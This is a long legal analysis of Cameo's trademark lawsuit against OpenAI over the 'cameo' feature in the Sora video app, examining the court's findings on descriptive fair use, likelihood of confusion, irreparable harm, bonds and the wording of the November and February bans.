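Cameo has a good answer in the way Sora used the word. Besides making cameo appearances in videos, users "made" a cameo by recording their face and voice, and celebrities "opened" their cameos so that others could use them. In these phrases, a cameo is a stored digital likeness with permission settings, a meaning that no definition in the November order covers. Judge Lee did not make this point, but it supports her conclusion better than her observation that the feature also worked for people who were not famous.

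The everyday meaning does not fit all of the videos either. A cameo is normally a small part, but many Sora users made themselves the star. Someone who generates a clip of himself singing opera at the Royal Albert Hall has the lead role, even though the clip is short.

Cameo can also point to other available names, such as the two it had suggested or OpenAI's own "Characters". None is a perfect synonym, and "avatar" might suggest a cartoon, while "virtual likeness" is clumsy. But OpenAI only needed a workable way to tell users what the feature did, and its launch materials already explained that in ordinary sentences. Judge Lee quoted the rule about alternative words but did not discuss any of these names in November.

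OpenAI warned that an injunction would eliminate the word's "dictionary meanings". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2025) avoided most of that problem by barring "Cameo" as "the name of any product, service, feature, or functionality" in Sora. Read literally, the order would still let OpenAI describe an actor's cameo in a film. A sentence such as "make a cameo in your friend's video" would be riskier because OpenAI had just used the word as the feature's name.

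### Which parts of the defence remain undecided?

Judge Lee did not decide in November whether OpenAI had used "cameo" as a mark or whether it had acted in good faith. OpenAI would have to win on both issues, and on descriptive use, for the defence to succeed at trial.

The evidence is mixed on whether OpenAI used "cameo" as a trademark. Gizmodo noted that OpenAI capitalised the feature's name, as companies usually do with brand names, but OpenAI's system card and original launch announcement used a lower-case "cameo". The watermark on the videos carried the Sora name and logo, which supports OpenAI's argument that "Sora" was the brand, but a product can carry more than one trademark. Courts consider whether a company used a word to attract the public's attention, and "cameo" was the name of the app's most heavily promoted feature.

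Good faith depends partly on what OpenAI knew and why it chose the name. OpenAI knew about Cameo's trademark by the time Cameo objected, but that does not by itself prove bad faith, because a business may honestly believe that it is using a word descriptively. Internal messages about the choice of name could be important. It would help the defence if they showed that staff picked "cameo" because it meant a brief appearance, but the choice would be much harder to defend if staff wanted people to think of Cameo's celebrity videos.

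## Why did the judge expect people to be confused?

OpenAI needed the fair use defence only because Judge Lee had already found that its use of "cameo" would probably confuse people. She made that finding in November, citing no consumer survey and only a few examples of people actually being confused. She relied mostly on the identical names and on how closely some Sora videos resembled Cameo's.

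### Forward and reverse confusion

Cameo alleged two kinds of confusion. Forward confusion means people think the newcomer's product comes from the earlier owner of the name, or has the owner's approval. For example, a Sora user might assume that Cameo had licensed its name to OpenAI. Reverse confusion happens when the newcomer is so much bigger that people think the earlier owner's product is the newcomer's. Someone who had heard of cameos only through Sora might find Cameo's website and assume that OpenAI ran it.

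Forward and reverse confusion also cause different harms. In forward confusion, the newcomer benefits from the owner's reputation, and people may blame the owner for the newcomer's faults. In reverse confusion, a very large newcomer may not need a small company's reputation, but it can become so closely associated with the name that the public takes the original owner for the imitator. A California software company has made that complaint about OpenAI's use of the name "Astra", according to Law360's *OpenAI's 'Astra' Name Causes 'Reverse Confusion,' Co. Says*.

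Ironhawk's lawsuit against Dropbox, which Judge Lee had cited on the question of registration, was also about reverse confusion. Ironhawk sold data-transfer software called SmartSync, and Dropbox later gave the name Smart Sync to a feature of its much better-known service. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit decided that a jury should hear the claim.

Cameo's situation looks like reverse confusion. Cameo said in its complaint that OpenAI had a reported valuation of $500 billion and that ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users, while Cameo had "only a fraction" of OpenAI's resources and reach. But Judge Lee of the Northern District of California decided the application on forward confusion and described the reverse theory in a footnote. Barceló (2026) wrote in *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026* that the November order reflected "a classic reverse-confusion problem", which fairly describes the two companies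 but not the judge's reasoning.

The judge did not explain the choice, though one theory was enough to support a temporary restraining order. Forward confusion also fitted Cameo's main fear about its reputation, that people would connect its name with "AI slop and deepfakes".

Forward confusion was probably also easier to assess than reverse confusion. In reverse-confusion cases, courts in the Ninth Circuit compare the conceptual strength of the earlier mark with the commercial strength of the later one. Judge Lee would have had to determine how strongly the public already connected the word "cameo" with OpenAI. ChatGPT's fame would not have established that connection, and Sora had been open to everyone for only about three weeks when she ruled.

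Cameo argued that people would assume it had partnered with OpenAI because they were used to hearing about such deals. It listed OpenAI's deals with *The Washington Post*, Walmart, the chip maker AMD, Vox Media and Reddit. Judge Lee repeated this argument when she introduced the theory, but it is not very strong. Many Sora users had probably never heard of the AMD deal, and anyone who followed OpenAI's deals closely might have noticed that nobody had announced one with Cameo.

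The celebrities gave people a better reason to assume a connection. Jake Paul, Ricky Berwick and Amouranth were on both services, and what they offered on each was called a "cameo". A fan who had bought a Cameo from Berwick and then read that his cameos were "open" on Sora could reasonably think the two companies were working together.

### The eight Sleekcraft factors

Federal courts in the western states judge whether confusion is likely using eight factors from *AMF v. Sleekcraft Boats*, a 1979 Ninth Circuit case in which the maker of Slickcraft boats sued the maker of Sleekcraft boats. The factors help a judge predict what buyers will think when there is little direct evidence. Judge Lee made the following findings in November.

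| Factor | Question | November finding |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of the mark | How distinctive and well known is the owner's name? | Favoured Cameo |
| Relatedness of the services | Do they complement each other, do similar things or attract the same kind of buyer? | Weighed heavily for Cameo |
| Similarity of the marks | How alike are the names as people meet them in the market? | Favoured Cameo |
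| Actual confusion | Has anybody made the mistake? | Marginally favoured Cameo |
| Marketing channels | Do the customers overlap, and do the companies advertise in similar ways? | Neutral |
| Buyers' care | Would a reasonably prudent buyer take the time to tell the products apart? | Favoured Cameo |
| Intent | Why did the newcomer choose the name? | Neutral |
| Expansion | Is either company likely to move into the other's market? | Neutral |

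A trademark owner can win with strong evidence on some of the eight factors and none on others. Judge Lee quoted a 2011 Ninth Circuit ruling that called the factors "an adaptable proxy for consumer confusion, not a rote checklist". She said four were particularly important here, evidently strength, relatedness, similarity and buyers' care. All four favoured Cameo, and none of the other four favoured OpenAI.

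The judge's finding on the strength of the trademark came from Cameo's registration and publicity. The other findings depended more on what Sora did and how people talked about it.

### Did dragons and pets make Sora different?

Services can count as related without competing directly if they are "similar in use and function", and Judge Lee found that Cameo would probably establish this, "at least in part".

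Judge Lee found that "a portion" of Sora's videos were "virtually indistinguishable" from Cameo's, because people could get a personalised celebrity video from either service. Sora could also make many videos that nobody would order from Cameo, such as a person flying on a dragon or a pet on the moon, and she accepted that its range was wider.

She did not say how large that portion was. Cameo had told the court that hundreds of users began making videos of Mark Cuban after he opened his likeness, but it gave no total for the whole feature. If most people used the feature to make videos of themselves and their friends, celebrity greetings were a small part of it. OpenAI could use figures showing this at trial to argue that the two services had less in common than the November opinion suggests.

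Figures like these would probably not defeat the claim by themselves. A company with a broad product can still cause confusion where that product overlaps with someone else's business. Otherwise a department store could use the name of any specialist shop, as long as it also sold many other things. People who used Sora for celebrity videos were also the most likely to know Cameo's name.

Judge Lee thought a generated greeting might look just like a real one. She supported this by quoting OpenAI's lawyers, who had written that the feature created "hyperreal videos". OpenAI would have had difficulty arguing otherwise, since realism was one of the app's main attractions.

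Even the fantasy videos overlapped somewhat with Cameo's business. Cameo told the court that Sora users could make AI videos of fictional characters, and that it had sold such videos itself through Cameo Kids since 2022. Judge Lee mentioned this in a footnote but did not rely on it. The overlap was limited because Cameo Kids used established characters, such as those from *Sesame Street*, while OpenAI's lawyers described users bringing their own pets and original cartoon characters into Sora.

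Cameo also showed the court three websites that other people had built around the feature: CameoAI.org, SoraCameos.app and CameoSora.com. SoraCameos.app listed celebrities whose likenesses were available in Sora, in a layout that Cameo said closely mimicked its own. The site is useful evidence that the two services had something in common, because someone outside both companies thought people would want to browse Sora's celebrities much as they browse Cameo's. It is weaker evidence that visitors mistook one company for the other. OpenAI did not run these websites, so it would not be entirely responsible for any confusion their design caused.

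### A birthday greeting from Jake Paul

Judge Lee's main example was a "happy birthday" message from Jake Paul or Mark Cuban. Paul is the better example because Cameo denied that Cuban was on its marketplace.

Suppose a woman wants Paul to wish her brother a happy birthday. Whether she orders the greeting on Cameo or generates it in Sora, her brother would receive a short vertical video of Paul apparently speaking to him by name.

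If the video came from Sora, the brother would see a watermark with the Sora name and logo. If he knew what Sora was, he would know the video was AI-generated. The length might be another clue, since Sora's clips lasted only ten seconds at launch, but a celebrity can record a short greeting too. Given Judge Lee's view of the technology, the brother might not be able to tell from Paul's face and voice whether Paul had really recorded the message. He also wouldn't learn from the video whether Cameo had anything to do with Sora.

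Those are separate mistakes, and only a mistake about Cameo's involvement matters for its trademark claim. If the brother believes that Paul really spoke to him, he is wrong that the video is authentic. He could make the same mistake about a video from the renamed "Characters" feature, and Cameo would have no trademark claim over that. He would normally have to see or hear the word "cameo" to think that Cameo was involved. His sister might say that she had sent him "a Jake Paul cameo", or he might see the word in a caption.

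Judge Lee did not separate these mistakes very clearly. She wrote several times that the videos might be indistinguishable, which could suggest that their realism was itself the problem. The resemblance matters because it makes the shared name more misleading. People would have had little reason to think of the celebrity-video company if Sora had used "cameo" for a tool that made charts, but a connection is much easier to believe when the word refers to a short personalised video of the same celebrity.

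This is also why the watermark did not settle the matter. OpenAI's lawyers pointed out that videos of "actual humans" carried it, so viewers could see where the videos came from. But viewers could still think OpenAI had a licence from Cameo. People are used to seeing one company's brand on another company's product. When they see an Intel sticker on a Dell computer, they understand that Intel was involved, even though the computer also has a Dell logo.

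Judge Lee gave a shorter version of this answer. She noted Cameo's concern that people would assume it had partnered with OpenAI, and added that the app and people on social media called the videos "Cameos" even though the watermark did not include that word.

The watermark still helps OpenAI somewhat, because an informed viewer who sees it is less likely to think Cameo produced the video alone. A jury might also decide that people who saw "Sora" on every clip understood "cameo" as Sora's own term for one of its features. But the watermark would count against OpenAI on reverse confusion, because viewers would learn from it to connect cameos with Sora.

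The sister is less likely to be mistaken than her brother. She opened an app called Sora and wrote the prompt herself, so she knew that Paul had not recorded the greeting. The only relevant mistake she could still have made was to believe that OpenAI and Cameo were partners.

### The same word and an inattentive audience

OpenAI did not dispute that its word looked and sounded the same as Cameo's plain-word trademark. But identical names do not always cause confusion. Delta Air Lines and Delta taps share a name without much trouble, because few people expect an airline to make bathroom fittings. Courts therefore consider how people come across the names in the market. Judge Lee noted that people saw "cameo" both in the Sora app and on social media, in connection with a related service. So her finding that the names were similar depended partly on her earlier finding that the services were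 related.

The press had also adopted OpenAI's use of the word. On 11 October 2025 the comedy show *Saturday Night Live* opened a joke by saying that Sora now let users "create cameos of themselves". The show had mentioned the company Cameo several times, so regular viewers had heard the name used for both services.

Cameo quoted this joke and several news reports to show that people called Sora's videos "cameos". Some of those reports could also help OpenAI. For example, National Public Radio told its audience that "cameo" was Sora's name for its deepfake videos of users, which would make listeners less likely to think of another company.

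To assess how carefully buyers choose, courts ask what a "reasonably prudent consumer" would do. They usually expect people to look more closely at an expensive or specialised purchase than at a cheap one. Judge Lee found that both companies offered short videos for entertainment and sharing, and that their audience was the general public, "without any particular sophistication". OpenAI's own lawyers had described Sora as a social media platform.

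Judge Lee did not discuss price, although it might have helped OpenAI. Someone about to pay Kevin O'Leary $1,500 for a greeting will probably check what they are buying. But most people who see a Cameo video did not pay for it, and OpenAI let people use Sora for free. Viewers may watch a clip for only a few seconds before scrolling.

Greater care might not have helped people much. Judge Lee found that the public had "no meaningful way" to tell the two product lines apart or to confirm whether Cameo was OpenAI's partner. This is slightly overstated, because from 28 October anyone who searched for the two names could have found news of the lawsuit, though few people would do that before watching a birthday greeting.

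### Who had actually mixed them up?

Cameo cited a customer-service chat, a post on X and some mistaken Instagram tags as evidence that people had already confused the two services.

In a chat on 13 October 2025, a customer told Cameo's support service that she was trying to make funny videos of herself, but that the product had wrongly identified her as a teenager. The support agent misunderstood and asked whether she wanted to become "a talent", Cameo's word for the people who sell videos on its marketplace. She said no and explained that she had made a cameo with her face, but that Sora had identified her as a teen and would not let her make videos with it. When Cameo told her that Sora was not its product, she replied that ChatGPT had told her to contact that address.

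Cameo argued that even OpenAI's own AI tools "confused" the two services. But trademark law concerns what people think, and a wrong answer from ChatGPT does not show that. It is also unclear what the customer thought. She knew she was using Sora, and she may have contacted Cameo only because ChatGPT gave her the wrong address. But she did not notice the mistake when the agent started talking about Cameo's marketplace, so she may have assumed that the two services were connected.

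The post on X was a reply to Mark Cuban's announcement that his cameos were open. The user asked whether Cuban was "automating his @Bookcameo with Sora 2" and added, "What. Could. Go. Wrong?" @Bookcameo is Cameo's account on X. Cameo took this to mean that the user thought Cuban was using Sora to fulfil orders on Cameo's marketplace. If so, the user was also wrong about Cuban, who, according to Cameo, did not sell videos there. The sarcastic ending suggests the post may have been a joke. Even so, this example comes closest to Cameo's theory, because the user connected Sora's feature with Cameo's service.

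Finally, some people had tagged @cameo, the company's official Instagram account, in posts about Sora's feature. The tags don't show whether these people thought Cameo was responsible for the feature or typed "@cameo" without checking whose account it was.

In her November opinion, Judge Lee of the Northern District of California mentioned the tags and "at least one" misdirected inquiry. She called the evidence limited and said it favoured Cameo only marginally.

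This did not hurt Cameo's application much. Judge Lee cited a 2014 case involving Wells Fargo in which the Ninth Circuit said that evidence of actual confusion was "of diminished importance" at the preliminary injunction stage. Companies usually ask for a preliminary injunction early in a lawsuit, before they have had time to collect much of this evidence. Cameo sued 28 days after OpenAI launched the app, when people still needed an invitation to join. If courts required evidence of many confused customers first, an early order would come too late to prevent much of the confusion.

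Courts can also accept indirect evidence of customer confusion. In the dispute between the company IYO and OpenAI's hardware business over the name "io", the Ninth Circuit treated the reactions of IYO's investors as a "proxy" for consumer confusion, at least to some extent, and found that this slightly favoured IYO. By that standard, Cameo's evidence was modest but not unusual.

The number of examples of confusion could matter more at trial. OpenAI used the name for about eight weeks, and by then Cameo will have had plenty of time to search its support messages and social media accounts from that period. If Cameo finds only a few more examples, OpenAI can argue that almost everyone understood the difference, but if it finds hundreds, the November evidence will look like an early sample of a larger problem.

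One of Cameo's own exhibits may also help OpenAI here. It is a Sora video in which an AI-generated Jake Paul calls Cameo "useless now". The joke works only if Sora and Cameo are rivals, so whoever made the video evidently knew that they were separate services. That makes it poor evidence that people confuse the two, though it is good evidence that they compete.

### Customers, motives and future plans

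Judge Lee treated marketing channels as a neutral factor because she had too little evidence. Cameo's only evidence of how it marketed itself arrived too late for her to consider. She also had no evidence on whether people who wanted a genuine celebrity video were the same people who wanted "a visually identical, AI-generated video".

OpenAI could argue that Cameo and Sora have different customers. Someone who pays for a Cameo wants a celebrity to spend a minute thinking about their friend, while a Sora user may just want to play with the software. Cameo's emphasis on authenticity supports this argument, because customers who value the celebrity's personal involvement are less likely to accept a generated clip instead. But the same person can want both at different times, and a customer who would never choose Sora over Cameo could still think the companies were partners.

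Evidence that both companies advertise on social media would probably add little to Cameo's case. So many businesses now market themselves online that the Ninth Circuit gave this factor little weight in the IYO case. Evidence that OpenAI had recruited the same celebrities to promote the same kind of video would be more specific and therefore more useful.

Judge Lee also found the expansion factor neutral. Courts usually consider it when two companies sell different things but one may move into the other's business. Here the services "arguably" competed already, and neither company had given her evidence of plans to expand further. Her view that they arguably competed is somewhat at odds with her finding on marketing channels, since competitors normally want some of the same customers. The likely explanation is that she had enough evidence to compare what the services did, but did not know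 who used them.

Intent was the third neutral factor, partly because confusion can be likely even when nobody intended it.

### What changed by February?

Press reports on the February order do not describe the evidence Cameo added by the 1 December deadline in the Northern District of California's temporary restraining order (TRO), or mention a consumer survey. Cameo may not have had time for a survey, because the deadline was ten days after the TRO and Thanksgiving fell in between, although the company could have started one earlier.

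The reports suggest that the marketing evidence made a difference. In November, Judge Lee had said she did not know enough about Cameo's marketing to make any finding about it. She later wrote that OpenAI was "employing a nearly identical marketing strategy", according to Creative Collaboration's *OpenAI must stop using ‘Cameo’ term, judge rules* (2026), a repost of a Mashable article. Bloomberg Law quoted the same words.

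The marketing-channel factor quite likely moved from neutral to Cameo's side, but the quotation does not prove it. It comes from a sentence that begins "In sum" and brings together several points, including that OpenAI used "cameo" as "the app-defining feature" to promote Sora. The judge could also have made those points to answer OpenAI's fair use defence, since a company that promotes its app with a word is probably doing more than describing something. A marketing strategy is also not quite the same as a marketing channel, because two companies can both use celebrities to attract customers and still reach different people.

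The strategy seems to have been to use celebrities. Wong reported that Cameo accused OpenAI of copying its marketing by getting Jake Paul, Mark Cuban, Ricky Berwick and Snoop Dogg to promote Sora and its new feature. If the judge accepted this, it could help Cameo show that the companies used similar marketing channels and that their services were related. It might also be evidence of OpenAI's intent, but the press reports do not mention a finding on that.

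Judge Lee did not change her view of the videos. Creative Collaboration reported that in the same summary she wrote that Sora's realistic videos were "at times, indistinguishable" from Cameo's. According to Wong, she also reasoned that the public might not be able to tell the two products apart because they had featured the same celebrities. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Taking Trademark Suit ‘Cameo’ Label Ban to Ninth Circuit* (2026) likewise described a finding that compared Cameo's paid celebrity messages with Sora's feature. The dragons and pets therefore do not seem to have helped OpenAI's case any more in February than in November.

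The judge became firmer about where OpenAI's usage came from. In November she suggested only that the broader online meaning of "cameo" "may have derived from" Cameo's trademark. By February she found that OpenAI used the word "in a manner derived from" the trademark. This could reflect new evidence, or she may have found Cameo's argument more convincing after another round of briefs.

Forward confusion also appears to have remained important. Wong described a concern that people would think OpenAI's feature was connected to Cameo, and would then associate Cameo with deepfakes. None of the press reports mentions a separate finding on reverse confusion.

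A survey could still test both theories before a trial. To test for forward confusion, researchers might show one group the Sora app with a feature called "cameo" and another group the same app with the feature called "Characters". They would ask both groups who made the feature and whether any other company had approved it. Some people might answer "Cameo" whatever the feature was called, because that company sells celebrity videos. The researchers would therefore subtract the share of the "Characters" group who gave that answer from the share of the "cameo" group who did, to estimate how much confusion the name itself caused. To test for reverse confusion, they would show people Cameo's website and ask whether OpenAI was behind it.

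## Why did the court act before trial, and what did it forbid?

Judge Lee predicted that Cameo would probably prove infringement, but to get an order before trial, Cameo also had to show why it could not wait for a verdict. Such an order makes a company change its behaviour before a jury has heard any witnesses, and the judge's prediction could turn out to be wrong.

### The four-part test

Federal courts apply a test from *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council*, a 2008 Supreme Court case about whales and the US Navy's sonar training off southern California. A party that wants a preliminary injunction must establish four things:

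1. It is likely to succeed on the merits, meaning on the legal claim itself.
2. It is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the injunction.
3. The balance of equities favours it. The judge compares the hardship each side would suffer if the decision went against it.
4. An injunction is in the public interest.

The Ninth Circuit had required a party with a strong legal case to show only a "possibility" of irreparable harm. The Supreme Court found that too lenient and required the party to show that harm was likely. It called a preliminary injunction "an extraordinary remedy never awarded as of right".

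The Ninth Circuit still allows a more flexible version of the test, known as the sliding scale. A party with a less certain legal case can get an injunction if it raises "serious questions" about the merits and the balance of hardships tips sharply in its favour. Its claim must be more than plausible and have a "fair chance of success". It must still show that irreparable harm is likely and that the order would serve the public interest. The Ninth Circuit confirmed in a 2011 case about logging in a burnt Montana forest that this approach remained valid after *Winter*.

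Judge Lee described both versions in her November opinion for the Northern District of California. She did not need the sliding scale because she found that Cameo had met the full *Winter* test. Cameo might not have qualified under the sliding scale, since she found that the hardships favoured Cameo but did not say that they did so sharply. If an appeals court had decided that Cameo had only a fair chance of winning, Cameo would have needed a stronger finding on hardship to keep its order.

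### What Congress changed in 2020

Trademark owners in California used to have a harder time establishing irreparable harm. In a 2013 dispute over the name of the Platters, a 1950s vocal group, the Ninth Circuit held that an owner had to prove irreparable harm with evidence, even after showing that it would probably win. The court was following *eBay v. MercExchange*, a 2006 Supreme Court patent case that ended the practice of granting injunctions almost automatically once a patent owner won.

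Congress reversed this for trademarks in the Trademark Modernization Act of 2020. A trademark owner who shows that an infringement claim is likely to succeed now gets a "rebuttable presumption" of irreparable harm, which means the judge assumes the harm is likely unless the other side brings evidence against it.

Companies sometimes rebut the presumption. In 2022 a federal appeals court in Philadelphia refused the maker of a pesticide called Centaur an injunction against a rival product called Senstar, because farmers chose such products carefully and nobody had produced evidence of actual confusion. OpenAI would have had difficulty making that argument, because anyone could use Sora for free and Judge Lee had already found that its audience had no special expertise.

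The presumption makes sense because a trademark owner often needs help before the damage can be measured. But it also makes the second part of the test depend on the first, so a mistake about likely confusion can lead to a mistake about harm.

### Would AI videos change what "Cameo" means?

Judge Lee found irreparable harm likely even without the presumption. Cameo said it had spent "nearly a decade" getting people to connect its name with authentic contact between celebrities and fans. The judge concluded that if OpenAI kept using the name, people would connect it with "mass-produced AI-generated content" instead, and that nobody could reverse the change.

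For example, suppose a man spends a few months watching Sora clips that everyone calls cameos. His sister then pays an actor to record him a message through Cameo. If he assumes software made it, the gift loses much of its value, because the point was that the actor took the time to record it. Cameo could perhaps calculate how many orders it lost, but it would struggle to estimate the financial harm from thousands of people valuing its videos less.

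The finding is plausible, but Judge Lee had little evidence for it. She cited a paragraph of Cameo's complaint but no survey or witness showing that anyone's view of the name had begun to change. She also relied on the Platters case for the principle that losing control of a reputation can be irreparable. But in that case the Ninth Circuit cancelled the injunction because the lower court had offered "platitudes" about reputation instead of evidence. Without the 2020 law, OpenAI could have used the same case against her finding. That law's presumption was therefore the safer basis for the November order.

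Cameo also sells AI-generated videos through Cameo Kids. OpenAI could argue that these videos had already begun to weaken the link between Cameo's name and authentic recordings. That argument has limited force, since few parents would mistake a cartoon character's greeting for a recording of a real person.

In the February order, Judge Lee discussed the content Cameo feared in more detail. According to Wong's account of the order, a connection with "AI slop and deepfakes featuring celebrities" would hurt Cameo's brand. The judge pointed to "troubling content already generated on the Sora application", in a passage that Creative Collaboration quoted. Users had made realistic fake videos of Martin Luther King Jr., some showing him stealing from a grocery store and running from the police.

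The King videos are an awkward example. King died in 1968 and could not have recorded his face and voice for the cameo feature, so users must have made the videos with Sora's ordinary prompts. OpenAI had also stopped allowing depictions of King by 17 October 2025, four months before the February order. The example still helps Cameo in one way, because someone who wrongly believed that Cameo was OpenAI's partner might blame Cameo for everything on Sora, including videos unrelated to the shared name.

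OpenAI had very likely renamed the feature by then, so Cameo was no longer suffering the harm that Judge Lee had described in November. The renaming would not normally defeat a request for an injunction, because OpenAI had done it under a court order, still claimed the right to use the word, and could have brought it back once the order expired.

### OpenAI's four objections

OpenAI argued first that there was no emergency, because Cameo had waited "a full month" after Sora's launch to ask for a restraining order. Delay matters because a company suffering urgent harm usually acts quickly. Judge Lee measured the delay from OpenAI's refusal to change the name, which came only eight days before Cameo applied for the order.

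Even counting from the launch, Cameo spent much of the month trying to avoid a lawsuit. Penalising it for that would encourage companies to sue before writing to the other side.

Elon Musk's company xAI had a much weaker excuse for its delay in the summer of 2026, when it challenged a Minnesota law against "nudify" apps, which make fake nude images of people. According to a post on Techdirt's *preliminary injunction* page, xAI asked for a restraining order nearly three months after the state enacted the law and three days before it took effect. Judge Donovan Frank refused, mainly because such a delay "suggests that harm is not immediate". Judges draw the same inference from delay in trademark cases, although these are very different from constitutional challenges to state laws.

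Second, OpenAI said Cameo faced only economic harm, which a jury could compensate with money. Judge Lee answered that damage to reputation and goodwill can be irreparable. OpenAI's point deserved a fuller reply, because courts sometimes award money for this kind of damage. In 1977 a federal appeals court approved about $678,000 in damages for Big O, a small group of tyre dealers, after Goodyear used the name "Bigfoot" for its own tyres. The court based the sum on what Big O would need to spend on advertising to correct the confusion.

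Cameo could ask for similar damages, but advertising cannot guarantee that people will return to their earlier understanding of a word, particularly while a much larger company is still using it differently. Stopping the use early would also be simpler than estimating years later how much advertising might undo its effects. On balance, Judge Lee's argument is stronger, although she gave it only a sentence.

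OpenAI's third objection was that an injunction would harm its ability "to successfully launch its Sora app" and other functions of Sora 2. Judge Lee replied that any such harm came from OpenAI's own use of a name that probably infringed a registered trademark. She cited a 1995 Ninth Circuit ruling, which held that profits lost from activity that probably infringes a trademark deserve "little equitable consideration".

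This reasoning again depends on the first part of the test, because if a jury later found that OpenAI had not infringed, OpenAI would have suffered the hardship for nothing. But the hardship was modest in any case, and far smaller than that of withdrawing a product, because OpenAI could keep the app running. It had to change labels, help pages and advertisements, and give up whatever recognition the feature's name had gained in the seven weeks between the app's launch and the order.

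Finally, OpenAI argued that the public had an interest in keeping the dictionary meanings of "cameo". Judge Lee held that preventing confusion serves the public interest. She said OpenAI's objection depended on the word being merely descriptive, a claim she had already rejected.

The judge's answers on the last three parts of the test followed largely from her answer on the first. This is common in trademark cases because confusion harms both the trademark owner and the public. But it is in some tension with the Supreme Court's description of a preliminary injunction as an extraordinary remedy.

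### Who pays if the forecast is wrong?

Rule 65(c) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure partly protects the restrained side against a court's mistaken forecast. A party that obtains a TRO or a preliminary injunction normally has to provide security, usually a bond. If the court later decides that it should not have restrained the other side, that side can claim its costs and damages from the bond.

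The size of the bond matters to the restrained company because, as the Supreme Court said in 1983, a party harmed by a mistaken injunction cannot recover damages if there is no bond. OpenAI could therefore have won at trial and still had to bear the whole cost of changing the name.

OpenAI asked for "a significant bond" in November but did not suggest a figure or provide evidence of its likely costs. At the hearing it asked to file another brief on the amount. Judge Lee refused because the application was an emergency, and then set no bond. In the Ninth Circuit, a court can set the bond at zero if there is no evidence that the order will cause damage, and the restrained party has to supply that evidence.

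OpenAI lost this point for lack of evidence, after Judge Lee had refused it more time. But it needed only a rough estimate of the cost of new labels and marketing, and it was in a much better position than Cameo to make one. The judge also said she would return to the question if she issued a preliminary injunction.

Press coverage of the February order does not mention a bond, so it is unclear whether the judge required one. OpenAI would have had better evidence by then, because it could have added up what the renaming had cost. Judges sometimes require only a token amount, such as $100, which would have given OpenAI almost no protection.

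### Reading the November ban

Judge Lee of the Northern District of California set out the November ban in one long sentence of the restraining order. It applied to the five OpenAI companies that Cameo had sued and to their officers, directors and employees. The exact wording mattered to OpenAI from the first day because a company that breaks such an order can be held in contempt of court and fined before any trial on infringement.

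The ban applied to "Cameo" and to any mark that included it or was "confusingly similar" to it. Judge Lee gave "Cameos", "CameoVideo" and "Kameo" as examples. The ban also covered "character cameos", a name OpenAI had introduced in late October, because it contained the word.

The phrase "confusingly similar" is less precise. Courts usually compare how names look, how they sound and what they mean. "Camio" would almost certainly have been too close, while "Guest Star" has a similar meaning but looks and sounds nothing like "Cameo". OpenAI could have asked the judge about a doubtful name, but it avoided the problem by choosing "Characters".

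The ban covered the word only "as the name of any product, service, feature, or functionality", which was narrower than what Cameo had requested. Chicago Tribune's *Celebrity video site Cameo gets temporary restraining order against OpenAI* (2025) reported that Cameo wanted to stop OpenAI from using the word "in connection with its video services". That phrase could also cover uses that don't name anything, such as a sentence in a blog post or a description of somebody's video.

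In summary, OpenAI could not call a feature "Cameo." Some press reports made the ban sound broader. Engadget's *OpenAI can't use the term 'Cameo' in Sora following temporary injunction*, for instance, described a ban on the word "in relation to any features" inside Sora.

The difference is clear in a film review but less so inside an app. A button marked "Add a cameo" would have been hard to defend, even in lower-case letters, because people learn a feature's name from its buttons. In March 2026, after the February order, OpenAI described Characters as "formerly known as the cameo feature". Cameo could object that this kept the old name in front of the public, and OpenAI could reply that it was telling users the name had changed to Characters. OpenAI has the better argument, at least for an occasional explanation, but using the same words as a permanent label would be riskier.

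The restriction applied to Sora's video products and services and to "any successor" video generation products, "however named". Without those words, OpenAI could have moved the feature to an app with a different name and called it "cameo" again. A video tool inside ChatGPT would probably have counted as a successor if it took over Sora's functions. The order would not have covered a "cameo" feature for writing stories, because that feature would not generate video. To block it, Cameo would have had to ask for another order, and would have found it harder to argue that the feature resembled its own service.

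Judge Lee also barred the name from related marketing, promotion and distribution, such as on websites, social media accounts and Apple's App Store. Without that ban, OpenAI could have changed the label inside Sora and kept advertising "cameos" to people who had not yet downloaded it.

The ban's effect on celebrities who promoted the feature is less clear. Jake Paul was not a defendant and could call his Sora likeness whatever he wanted in his own posts. But federal injunctions also bind people who know about the order and work with the defendant to get around it. If OpenAI had paid Paul to keep advertising "Sora cameos", both might have violated the order. The same rule would apply to independent websites such as CameoAI.org, which the order did not otherwise bind.

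Finally, the ban was limited to commerce in the United States, as the Lanham Act largely is. In a 2023 case about remote controls for heavy machinery, the Supreme Court held that the act's infringement provisions cover only domestic use of a mark in commerce. OpenAI had also launched Sora in Canada, and the order would have let it keep the old name there. But running the same app under two sets of labels would have been inconvenient, and American users could have seen the Canadian advertising online.

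### How the February wording compares

The core of the February ban was similar. According to Bloomberg Law, it barred OpenAI from using "cameo" or any confusingly similar mark as the name of a product, service or feature within Sora. Eslinger (2026), in *OpenAI's Video App Can't Use 'Cameo' As TM Case Proceeds*, likewise described a ban on using the word for a component of the app. Engadget's *Federal court rules that OpenAI must stop using the term 'Cameo'* described it more loosely as a ban on the term and any variation likely to cause confusion.

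These reports do not mention successor products, marketing channels or the limit to American commerce. Judge Lee may well have kept all three, since judges often base a preliminary injunction on the wording of the earlier TRO, and a short news report could easily omit them. But she could also have changed them after another round of briefs. The successor wording matters most because OpenAI closed Sora in March. If the February order included it, OpenAI still could not use the name for a similar feature in a replacement app while the lawsuit continued; otherwise, the order now restrains much less.

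The clearest change was in the length of the ban, which under the February order lasts as long as the lawsuit does. Only a final judgment could make the ban permanent, although Engadget reported in November that the December hearing would decide this. Cameo's chief executive, Steven Galanis, understood that the first order was temporary and said he hoped OpenAI would "agree to stop using our mark permanently", which would have settled the question of the name without a trial.

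### What could OpenAI still do?

The November order allowed OpenAI to keep the feature itself. People could still record their faces and voices, give others permission to use them and generate videos from them. OpenAI did not have to delete the likenesses it had already stored, and a user who had made a "cameo" in October could keep using it under the new name.

Users could also keep calling the videos cameos. The order did not require OpenAI to block the word in prompts or remove it from people's captions. OpenAI also did not have to publish a correction telling users that it had no connection with Cameo. Cameo had asked for a sworn report on OpenAI's compliance with any injunction, but the November order did not require one.

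The ban therefore only partly addressed Cameo's concern. It could stop OpenAI from teaching more people to use the word "cameo" for AI videos, but it could not undo that association for people who had already learned it.

### A brand name is not a face

The rulings also did not decide who may put a person's face or voice into an AI-generated video. Cameo's claims all concern its own business. The celebrities on its marketplace have separate rights in their identities, which Cameo did not ask the court to enforce.

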